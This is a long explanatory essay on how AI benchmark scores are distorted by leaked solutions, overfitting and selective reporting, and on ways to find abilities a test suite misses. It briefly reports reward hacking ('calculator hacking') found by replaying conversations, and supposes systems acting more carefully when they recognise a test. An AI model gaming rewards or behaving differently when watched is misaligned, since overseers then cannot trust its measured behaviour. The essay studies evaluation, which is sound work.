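Solutions can leak even when nobody posts the test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. Programmers had already fixed all of them, and the fixes and the notes describing them are online. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, has stopped reporting scores on it and explains its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

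OpenAI's engineers first audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some of the automatic tests rejected working programs because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that weren't in the description. If no model could solve those 82 problems without inside information, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

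The flaws and the leaks made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that the problem description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some fixes or problem descriptions word for word.

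A newer case involves Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checks, although the task doesn't mention any. Music textbooks give standard ranges, so this could be a good guess. Schaeffer and Räuker found better evidence of a leak. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model still followed the hidden rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly replicated their work.

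### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also write thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark and train a model on those, without using the real questions. This doesn't necessarily distort the score, because practice can improve the skill being tested, just as a child who practises a thousand sums usually gets better at arithmetic. The training becomes overfitting when the model learns features of the test that don't matter elsewhere, such as its answer format or what its graders tend to reward.

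One way to check for overfitting is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that success rates fell on the altered tasks, from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

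In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They gave three copies of a small model the same amount of training but varied the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They then measured how often each copy beat Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

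| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score dropped slightly, so a large rise on ArenaHard is not evidence of general improvement. The gain isn't worthless, though, because we wouldn't expect practice in chatting to teach a model much of the law or medicine that MMLU tests.

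Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask anything they like, but they often ask the same things, which makes the benchmark easier to train for. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they collected in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually produce several variants of a model before a release. If they test them all and report the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose a developer has 25 equally good variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 500 items. The standard error of each score is

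√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The highest of 25 independent scores is on average about 1.97 standard errors above the true value. The developer would therefore report about 83.5%, 3.5 points too high, even though all the variants are equally good and none was trained on the test items. If the developer tested the winner again on 500 new items, it would score 80% on average.

Real variants inflate the score less because they tend to get the same items wrong. If a test happens to contain many easy items, all the variants benefit and none of them pulls ahead. When the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks to

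3.5 × √(1 − ρ)

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the inflation in the example from 3.5 points to about 2.2. Variants of a single model are probably more alike than these models were, so the inflation could be smaller still.

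Larger tests also reduce this inflation. With 50,000 items instead of 500, the 25 independent variants would inflate the score by only about a third of a point. These calculations assume that the developer makes all the variants before seeing any scores. A developer who uses each score to decide what to try next can inflate the result much more in the worst case.

Selection of this kind happens in practice. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the team, most of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20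 points on each score. Cohere could still have moved up the leaderboard by publishing only the higher one. (Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

### Rebuilding a test from scratch

Researchers can find out how much these problems matter by writing a new test by the same procedure as the old one and comparing the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with smaller images, after almost ten years of intensive use. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

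Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because their new images were slightly harder, even though they had copied the original procedure closely. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the old test. If a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost less than older ones, and the rankings hardly changed. A lower score on a rebuilt test is therefore not enough to prove overfitting.

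Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care over difficulty. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Other people could barely tell the new problems from the old ones, and solved slightly more of the new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, although they could solve very few problems on either. These results are for some of the newer models:

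| Model | GSM8K | New problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |

The leading models of the time were barely affected, perhaps because they could solve such easy problems whether or not they had seen them before. The same seven models took the top seven places on both tests. Below those places, GSM8K scores could be misleading. For example, Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, beat Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K but scored 7 points lower than it on the new problems.

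Leaked questions caused only part of the drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The correlation between this measure and the drop in score was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, but it did not assign especially high probabilities to the GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

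More recent results also suggest that leaks distort rankings less than scores. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they added a deliberately contaminated model to the GSM8K ranking, that model fell 17 places on the paraphrases, so the method can detect an unfair advantage. In most cases the public models either had little contamination or had all benefited about equally. But these models were old, mostly from the generations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and ERNIE's results suggest that leaks can now help some models much more than others.

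*GIM* (2026), which describes a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, compares results on public and private questions. Ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model did conspicuously better on the public set. This is good evidence that public questions don't always inflate scores. The result may apply less to older benchmarks, whose questions have had years to spread.

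### Remedies

Most of the remedies work against one or two of the four mechanisms and leave the others alone.

The most common defense against leaks is to keep the questions private. Burnell and colleagues recommend this for every cognitive test, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes only a few examples and a leaderboard. Privacy stops questions from leaking through the web, but anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a few problems that they never sent. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes. Tier 4 of FrontierMath was almost entirely private, and its faulty problems went uncorrected for nearly a year. Privacy also doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. This may be one reason why private tests saturate too, as Akhtar and colleagues found with the few in their sample.

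Freshly written questions can't have leaked, but they are expensive. The GSM8K replacement, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem, including the checks on difficulty. The questions also stop being fresh once somebody publishes them or a developer trains on them. Zhang and colleagues promised to release theirs by June 2025 so that others could check the work.

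Generating variants takes much less work. A program can turn one word problem into a million versions with different names and numbers. A model that remembers only the original answer will fail them, but one that has learned the template will pass even if it can't solve a problem with a different structure. Rewording can also accidentally change the difficulty. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, models that nobody had deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Without correcting for this, Xiao and Cheng would have found contamination nearly everywhere.

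A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every copy of a test file. Developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included the file. The method relies on developers to filter their data, and it fails when someone copies a question into a blog post without the string. A canary string could not have protected the solutions to SWE-bench Verified, which were in public code before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends strict filtering and password protection for test files, and privately written tasks where designers can afford them. By February 2026, OpenAI had switched to reporting scores on SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

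Burnell and colleagues also want an independent organisation to audit the tests and the results. This should make it harder for a developer to hide bad scores, but Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked and still let some of them withdraw scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once. An outside tester usually can't inspect the training data, so it may not know that a model was trained on similar tasks.

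These measures work better together. An independent tester who gave each model one attempt at new, private questions would deal with both leaks and selection. Training on similar tasks could still distort scores, because it also raises scores on new questions of the same type. To detect it, the tester would need questions that require the same ability in a different form.

### How a suite loses coverage

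Suppose a suite has one test of flexible planning, made up of 800 scenarios from games whose goals change partway through, like those in *Turn Bench*. When the test is new, no developer has trained for it, so a score of 40% is fairly good evidence that a model plans inflexibly. Then companies begin to quote their scores in launch reports, and one of them generates 100,000 similar games, trains a model on them and scores 95%. The model may now be a better planner in general, or it may have learned that the goal in these games usually changes around the tenth turn and still be unable to rearrange a week of appointments after a cancellation.

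In the second case, the suite has lost coverage even though it still has all its tests. A coverage grid that counts items would still show 800 in the same cells. The reader would be worse off than before the test existed, when an empty cell at least showed that nobody had checked.

The risk of distorted scores is greatest for the abilities that most need new benchmarks. Dozens of teams have written mathematics tests, so a model that has overfitted to one is likely to do worse than expected on some of the others. Metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have far fewer tests, and a suite may contain only one for each. If developers train for that test, the suite has no other score for the same ability to compare with the inflated one.

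Designers can reduce the risk by writing at least two tests in different formats for each ability and holding one back until developers have had time to train for the other. If a model's score rises on both, the ability has probably improved, but if it rises only on the test developers know, the cell should count as a gap again. The ARC Prize Foundation has done something similar by changing the format of its puzzles between versions, but few other benchmarks have a successor ready when developers start to train for them.

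## How can one find what a suite has missed?

Checking a suite against a list of abilities can't reveal an ability that is missing from the list. Before language models, hardly anyone would have listed "knowing which letters are in a word" as a separate ability, because every adult who can read has it. Models' weakness at this became well known after users noticed that they miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Researchers have several ways to look for such abilities, and statisticians have a method for estimating how much a search has missed.

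### Failures from real use

The most direct way to find what a suite has missed is to examine records of a system's failures in use. For each failure, an analyst can work out what the system needed to do, then check which existing test would have predicted the problem. Suppose a scheduling assistant keeps offering Friday afternoons to a client who has politely declined them three times. If the assistant had failed a test of taking hints, the suite predicted the problem. If it had passed such a test, the test may be too easy or the developer may have trained for it. If the suite has no similar test, the failure may point to an ability that nobody listed.

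OpenAI looks for failures before release by replaying old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found one that narrower tests had missed, "calculator hacking", in which a model earns reward in training without doing the intended task. Public chat data also gave useful estimates, so outside researchers could do something similar without a company's private records.

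However, replay can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day.

Records of real use also leave out failures that nobody notices, such as plausible but wrong tax advice. And people stop asking for things an AI system does badly, so its worst abilities may hardly appear in these records.

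### Models that invent tests

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It adjusts the difficulty after seeing how the subject does. If the task is too similar to earlier ones, the scientist discards it. Otherwise, the subject attempts it several times, and the program or another model marks the answers.

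With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic marking, which was slightly too generous, but agreed less on very difficult tasks.

The search was still finding new tasks after 5,000 rounds. About 20% of the scientist's proposals were new at the end, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, but this showed only that GPT-4o kept looking in the same places, not that the collections were complete. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. Some were unlike anything GPT-4o had proposed, such as designing a language for an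 underwater species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

A new task doesn't necessarily require a new ability. The echolocation task, for example, may need only imagination and knowledge of languages. All the tasks were single text exchanges, so they couldn't reveal weaknesses that build up over a long conversation. *FailureScope* (2026) covers some of these with 363 multi-turn tasks in 11 skill categories, including recovering from errors and managing several topics at once. Models that learned mostly from human writing may still all miss abilities that people rarely write about.

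### Sorting questions and failures

A long list of failures is hard to interpret until someone groups them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the grouping for the questions in a benchmark. A language model describes the ability each question requires, and a program groups similar descriptions, then splits each group into smaller ones. This produces a tree with the whole benchmark at the root and single questions at the tips. A statistical test then finds the branches where a model scores significantly below a chosen threshold.

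On MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse shapes. Training a model on new problems aimed at its weak branches improved its accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. But the method can only sort questions that have already been collected, so if MATH had contained no trigonometry, the tree would have had no branch for it.

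Grouping failures can also hide the rarest ones. *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from five existing benchmarks to search for failures, and treats failures that fit no cluster as noise. These could easily include the first example of an unlisted weakness.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that benchmarks leave out. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, each labelled with a concept such as "coding syntax". They measured how strongly the questions in ten benchmarks activated each pattern in a Llama model. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing. Many of the missing concepts involved the AI system discussing itself or its instructions,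 and others involved law.

Not every missing concept is a problem. Another model rated only 5% to 34% of the concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. Concepts are also closer to topics than to abilities, so a suite could mention contracts often without testing whether a model can negotiate one. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that they can only find gaps in concepts the tool has learned. The method won't show that a suite lacks a concept if the model has no internal pattern for it.

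### Controls from research on animals

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans toured Germany answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Psychologists discovered that he was responding to tiny movements his owner made without realising it. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, argue that AI researchers should routinely look for such alternative explanations. In one of their examples, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules instead of the general idea of matching.

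Rane and colleagues applied this approach to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. They gave GPT-4o several versions of the task:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three items, A, B and C | 100% |
| Animals in order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words with a hidden order, learned from feedback | 40% |

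In the last version, the model saw neighbouring pairs from a hidden sequence of seven words and learned from feedback, within three to five trials, which word in each pair to choose. When it then had to choose between words that had never appeared together, it did no better than chance (50%).

If a benchmark had contained only questions like those in the first row, researchers would have credited GPT-4o with a general ability that it applied unreliably. But the last version also requires the model to suspect, without being told, that the words have an order, so its failure may have more to do with looking for hidden structure than with transitive inference. A control can in this way lead researchers to an ability they weren't testing for. They still need an ability to start from, so controls are better for splitting up known abilities than for finding entirely unfamiliar ones.

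### Estimating how much remains

Biologists face a similar problem when they count species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a catalogue of observed types is easy to mistake for the whole world. Ronald Fisher and two colleagues showed in 1943 that the rarest species in a sample provide information about the species missing from it. In 1953 I. J. Good published a simple estimate, now called the Good-Turing estimate, based on this idea.

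Suppose a company collects 200 failures and sorts them into 40 types. Twelve types occurred once and six occurred twice. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about

types seen once / failures = 12/200 = 6%

This works because a failure removed at random from the 200 can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its type would be new only if none of the other 199 failures shared it, which is true of the 12 failures whose type occurred once. The chance of picking one of those is 12 in 200, or 6%. A standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

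Another formula, known as Chao1, estimates the smallest plausible number of types:

types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 40 + 144/12 = 52

The company has therefore probably seen at most 40 of 52 types, or 77%, even though about 94% of its failures would be of types it has already seen. Both figures can be right because the unseen types are mostly rare. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, explains that the method doesn't require any assumption about how common the different types are. However, it gives only a lower limit on the number of types.

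A third formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types a further search would find. If four types occurred three times, the estimate for a search t times as long as the first begins

12t − 6t² + 4t³ − …

For another 200 failures, t is 1 and these terms give 10 new types. For another 600, t is 3 and the terms are 36, −54 and 108, so the running total goes from 36 to −18 to 90. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the method as reliable up to t = 1 but says it may be unstable beyond that.

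### Why AI failures don't behave like butterflies

These estimates assume that the sample is random, the population is fixed, and everyone agrees on the types. Failures of AI systems usually violate all three assumptions.

A company's 200 failures might come from complaints, and some customers complain far more than others. If one customer reports the same rare failure five times, it no longer counts as a type seen once, and the estimate is too low. Searches by other models have the same problem, because each scientist model tends to propose certain kinds of task. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the 20% of proposals that were still new at the end gave some evidence about GPT-4o's remaining ideas, but not about the tasks that only Claude would propose.

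The population also changes whenever a developer releases a new model or customers find a new use for an old one. One can't learn from a sample of chatbot conversations how often an agent will delete the wrong file.

The estimate may depend most on how the analyst defines types of failure. The Good-Turing estimate is 0% if every failure counts as the same type, "wrong answer", and 100% if each counts as its own type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strongly this choice affects real data. They divided recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each division put more of the data into states with few examples. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples.

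Even if people agreed perfectly on the types of failure, they still wouldn't know how many abilities are missing, because one missing ability can cause a dozen types of failure and a single type can have several causes.

### Real uses with language models

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and the team grouped them into 538 types. A tester who recalculates the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough may have stopped during a lucky streak. The team therefore developed an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the tester checks it.

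Simulated tests that drew sessions at random from this collection needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new type of failure. Even then, up to two-thirds of later failures could still have been of new types, because only about 15% of sessions contained any failure. The tests would have needed fewer sessions to reach the 10% limit if failures had been grouped into broader types than the 538 fine-grained ones used here.

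The method can correct for a known difference between the test sessions and real use, and for an automatic judge's mistakes if people check some of its decisions. But it treats all failures as equally serious. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how much knowledge language models have that hasn't yet appeared in their answers. They repeatedly prompted models for the names of theorems and diseases, checked the answers against databases, and used a smoothed version of the Good-Toulmin formula to predict how many more would appear with 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5's answers included more theorems than GPT-4o's (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

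Some of the other estimates contradict each other. One Mistral model was estimated to know 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, although the second group includes the first. The method seems unreliable when extrapolating a hundredfold, even with smoothing, so the reversed ranking is weak evidence that GPT-4o knew more theorems.

Both teams counted clearly defined things, but neither estimated how many abilities a benchmark suite had missed. There is also no agreed population of abilities from which to draw a random sample, so the 6% and the 52 types are only illustrations when applied to a suite. A falling rate of new discoveries is still worth reporting, as long as readers know who searched, where they looked and how they sorted the results.

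### Predicting somebody else's benchmark

Another way to check a suite is to see whether it predicts results on a benchmark that other people build later. The suite's designers would publish a predicted score for each model before anyone ran the new test. Independent designers are likely to make different choices about what to test, so large prediction errors could reveal something missing from the suite.

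The ARC-AGI series provides an example in hindsight. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were almost level on the first two versions but about 70 points apart on the third, so a suite containing only the first two would have predicted that result badly. (The same foundation designed all three versions, so this was an easier test for the suite than an outsider's benchmark would have been.)

A successful prediction is harder to interpret because strong models tend to do well on most tests. A suite could therefore predict scores on a new benchmark fairly accurately without covering the abilities that benchmark requires. The designers should show that the full suite predicts those scores better than a model's average score or release date does. They should also check the errors for individual models. If the suite predicts 60% for two models and they score 40% and 80%, the average error is zero,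 but the suite has missed whatever separates them.

Zhou and colleagues' predictions for unseen benchmarks and Zhu's hidden work benchmarks are partial versions of this check, but both used tests that already existed. Williams and colleagues came closer to a real forecast by predicting rates of misbehaviour in real use, which developers can compare with what happens after release. However, they did not predict scores on a new benchmark.

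The check also can't find an ability that every designer overlooks. If nobody thinks to test whether models can take a hint, scores on the old suite may predict scores on every new benchmark very well, even though the suite doesn't test that ability.

### Can any finite set of tests represent general ability?

Raji and colleagues would object to trying to fill the gaps at all. They argue that every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context, so none can represent an open-ended ability such as language understanding. They compare a benchmark that claims to do so to a museum that claims to contain everything, and write that the solution to the museum's problems is "not to add more rooms". They set artificial general intelligence aside and discuss narrower claims, but their argument applies even more strongly to a claim of competence at everything.

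Pollsters can get a good estimate of how millions will vote from 1,000 people because they know who the voters are and can select them at random. A company can similarly sample this month's coding sessions to estimate how a model will do on next month's, provided the two are alike. But nobody can draw a random sample from everything that language understanding might involve. This kind of sampling therefore suits tests of particular uses, which Raji and colleagues also favour.

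A test of an ability doesn't have to sample every task that uses it. If a small number of abilities explain success across many tasks, well-chosen questions that test those abilities can support predictions about untested tasks. This requires a sound theory of the abilities, and the benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticised didn't have one. The designers of GLUE, a popular test of language understanding, began with about 30 suggestions from an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly by licensing and file format. Newer lists, such as Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, at least start from research on cognition, but their designers still have to show that the listed abilities predict success in unfamiliar situations.

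Even a suite built on a good theory could test an ability in too few contexts. About 45% of the images in ImageNet came from the United States, while China and India supplied about 1% each. Other researchers found that image searches for weddings and spices produced very different pictures in Hindi than in English. A suite could include thousands of object-recognition questions at every level and still give little indication of how well a system would recognise objects in an Indian kitchen.

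For broad abilities, Raji and colleagues recommend methods such as analysing errors, auditing systems for harm and writing questions designed to expose weaknesses. These methods resemble the searches described above, and a developer could use them alongside a suite. The remaining disagreement is whether to call the suite's score a measure of general ability. The case for doing so is weak unless the score also predicts performance on tasks and in settings that the suite's designers did not choose.

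## What would a pass on every test certify?

Suppose a suite has enough items in every cell of its grid, nobody can find an ability it has missed, and a system passes every test. To conclude that the system is as capable as a person, evaluators would still need to settle which people they mean, how the scores combine, how many failures the tests could have missed, and exactly what system was tested. Evaluators who make these choices after seeing the scores could make the same strong system pass or fail.

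### The comparison group

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. Evaluators test the system on tasks for all ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and calculate what percentage of those people the system outscores on each faculty. The people and the system get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge people develop through schooling and adult life.

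The same system can get a different verdict when it is compared with a different sample of people. On a hypothetical reasoning test, these adults average 50 points and engineers average 65, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A system that scores 66 would outscore about 95% of the adults but only 54% of the engineers.

A system that beats the human median on all ten faculties has done more than match a typical adult, because few people are above the median on everything. If the ten scores followed bell curves and every pair correlated at 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores were unrelated, it would be 1 in 1,024. The test is still a reasonable measure of breadth, but the typical adult in the sample would fail it.

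The strongest result Burnell and colleagues discuss is a system that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They say that such a system could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of abilities, but that evaluators would need to investigate further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. Sample size is part of the problem, because even if a system outscored all 100 people in a sample, 3% of adults could still be better than it, at 95% confidence. To support a claim to the 99th percentile, the system would have to outscore everyone in a sample of about 300.

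The test also needs questions that very few people can answer. If one adult in ten gets full marks, a perfect score can't show that a system is above the 90th percentile.

### Combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues average their ten domains with equal weights, so nine perfect scores and a zero give 90%. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

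*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter total, based on the generalised mean. For n scores between 0 and 1, this is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. The coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

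The table shows what these rules give for a made-up system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, and for the two OpenAI models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. GPT-5's 58% comes from the earlier version of their paper. A system that scored 50% on both abilities would get 50% under every rule.

| Rule | Invented system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 50% | 27% | 58% |
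| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 32% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's 24% is less exact than it looks. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so the paper replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which makes its result very sensitive to the floor. With a floor of 1%, its geometric mean would be 39% instead of 16%, and its coherence score would be about 36%. I doubt

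 that any memory test could tell a millionth of human ability from a hundredth.

The paper also supports its measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of 10% and 18% at two settings. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

The right rule for combining scores depends on the purpose. An average is useful for tracking progress because it rises whenever any ability improves. The lowest score suits a claim of general competence, since skill at mathematics doesn't make up for having no memory. But the lowest score stays at zero as long as one ability does, even if all the others improve. Measurement error also tends to pull it down. If a system's true score is 80% in all ten domains and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of the ten results will average about 74%.

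Burnell and colleagues avoid the choice by publishing a profile with no grand total, so a hospital and a law firm can each look at the abilities they need. The same problem arises within each faculty, because its score combines several sub-abilities. For instance, GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning included a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. For judging general competence, the most defensible rule seems to be that evaluators set a minimum score for every ability before testing and publish these minimums with the full profile.

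### Failures that a perfect score can miss

A system that makes no mistakes on a test may still make them in use. If it passes n independent items without a failure, the highest failure rate f that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

which works out at roughly 3/n. After 300 items without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 1%. On a service that handles a million requests a day, that would be 10,000 failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the system would have to pass about 30,000 items in a row.

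The limit is much looser for each ability. If the 300 items are split equally among ten abilities, each ability has only 30 items, and its failure rate could be nearly 10%.

Asking 30 questions ten times each would produce 300 answers but wouldn't solve this problem, because repeats provide no information about other questions. Repeats are still worth having, since Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results on the same task can vary wildly between attempts, especially when the task has many steps. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the test items, so a perfect score on polite emails in English puts no limit on the failure rate for angry emails in Portuguese.

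### What sat the test

A commercial AI system is a model plus its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs.

They acknowledge that this makes intelligence depend partly on the harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Giving the human participants the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

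A pass applies only to the configuration tested. On ARC-AGI-3, for instance, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with an adapter than with the standard harness. If a certificate named only the model, a buyer could not tell which result to expect. If the developer later changed the instructions or removed a tool, the evaluators would need to repeat at least some of the tests.

A system may behave differently outside a test, even with the same configuration. Abilities are hard to fake, leaks and lucky guesses aside, so a pass is fairly good evidence of what a system can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what the system tends to do. An accounting assistant might spot every fraudulent invoice when told to look for fraud in a test, then approve one at work because its instructions emphasise speed. A system may also be more careful when it recognises that it is being tested. Both are reasons to test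 propensities separately, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

### From separate abilities to a job

Tests of single abilities usually make it obvious which ability to use, but work often doesn't. An assistant helping to plan a wedding may need to remember in June that a guest mentioned a nut allergy in February, notice that the caterer's new menu contains almonds, and raise this tactfully with a couple who have already paid. It could pass separate tests of memory, attention and social cognition and still never connect the menu with the allergy.

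Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time, and a test of short questions can't measure how well it recovers from mistakes.

Tests of problem solving and social cognition, the two composite faculties, cover some of this, but Burnell and colleagues would still require a test of the actual workflow. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A pass on either suite would give an employer good reason to try the system on the job, but it wouldn't replace that trial.

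### Contracts that depend on AGI

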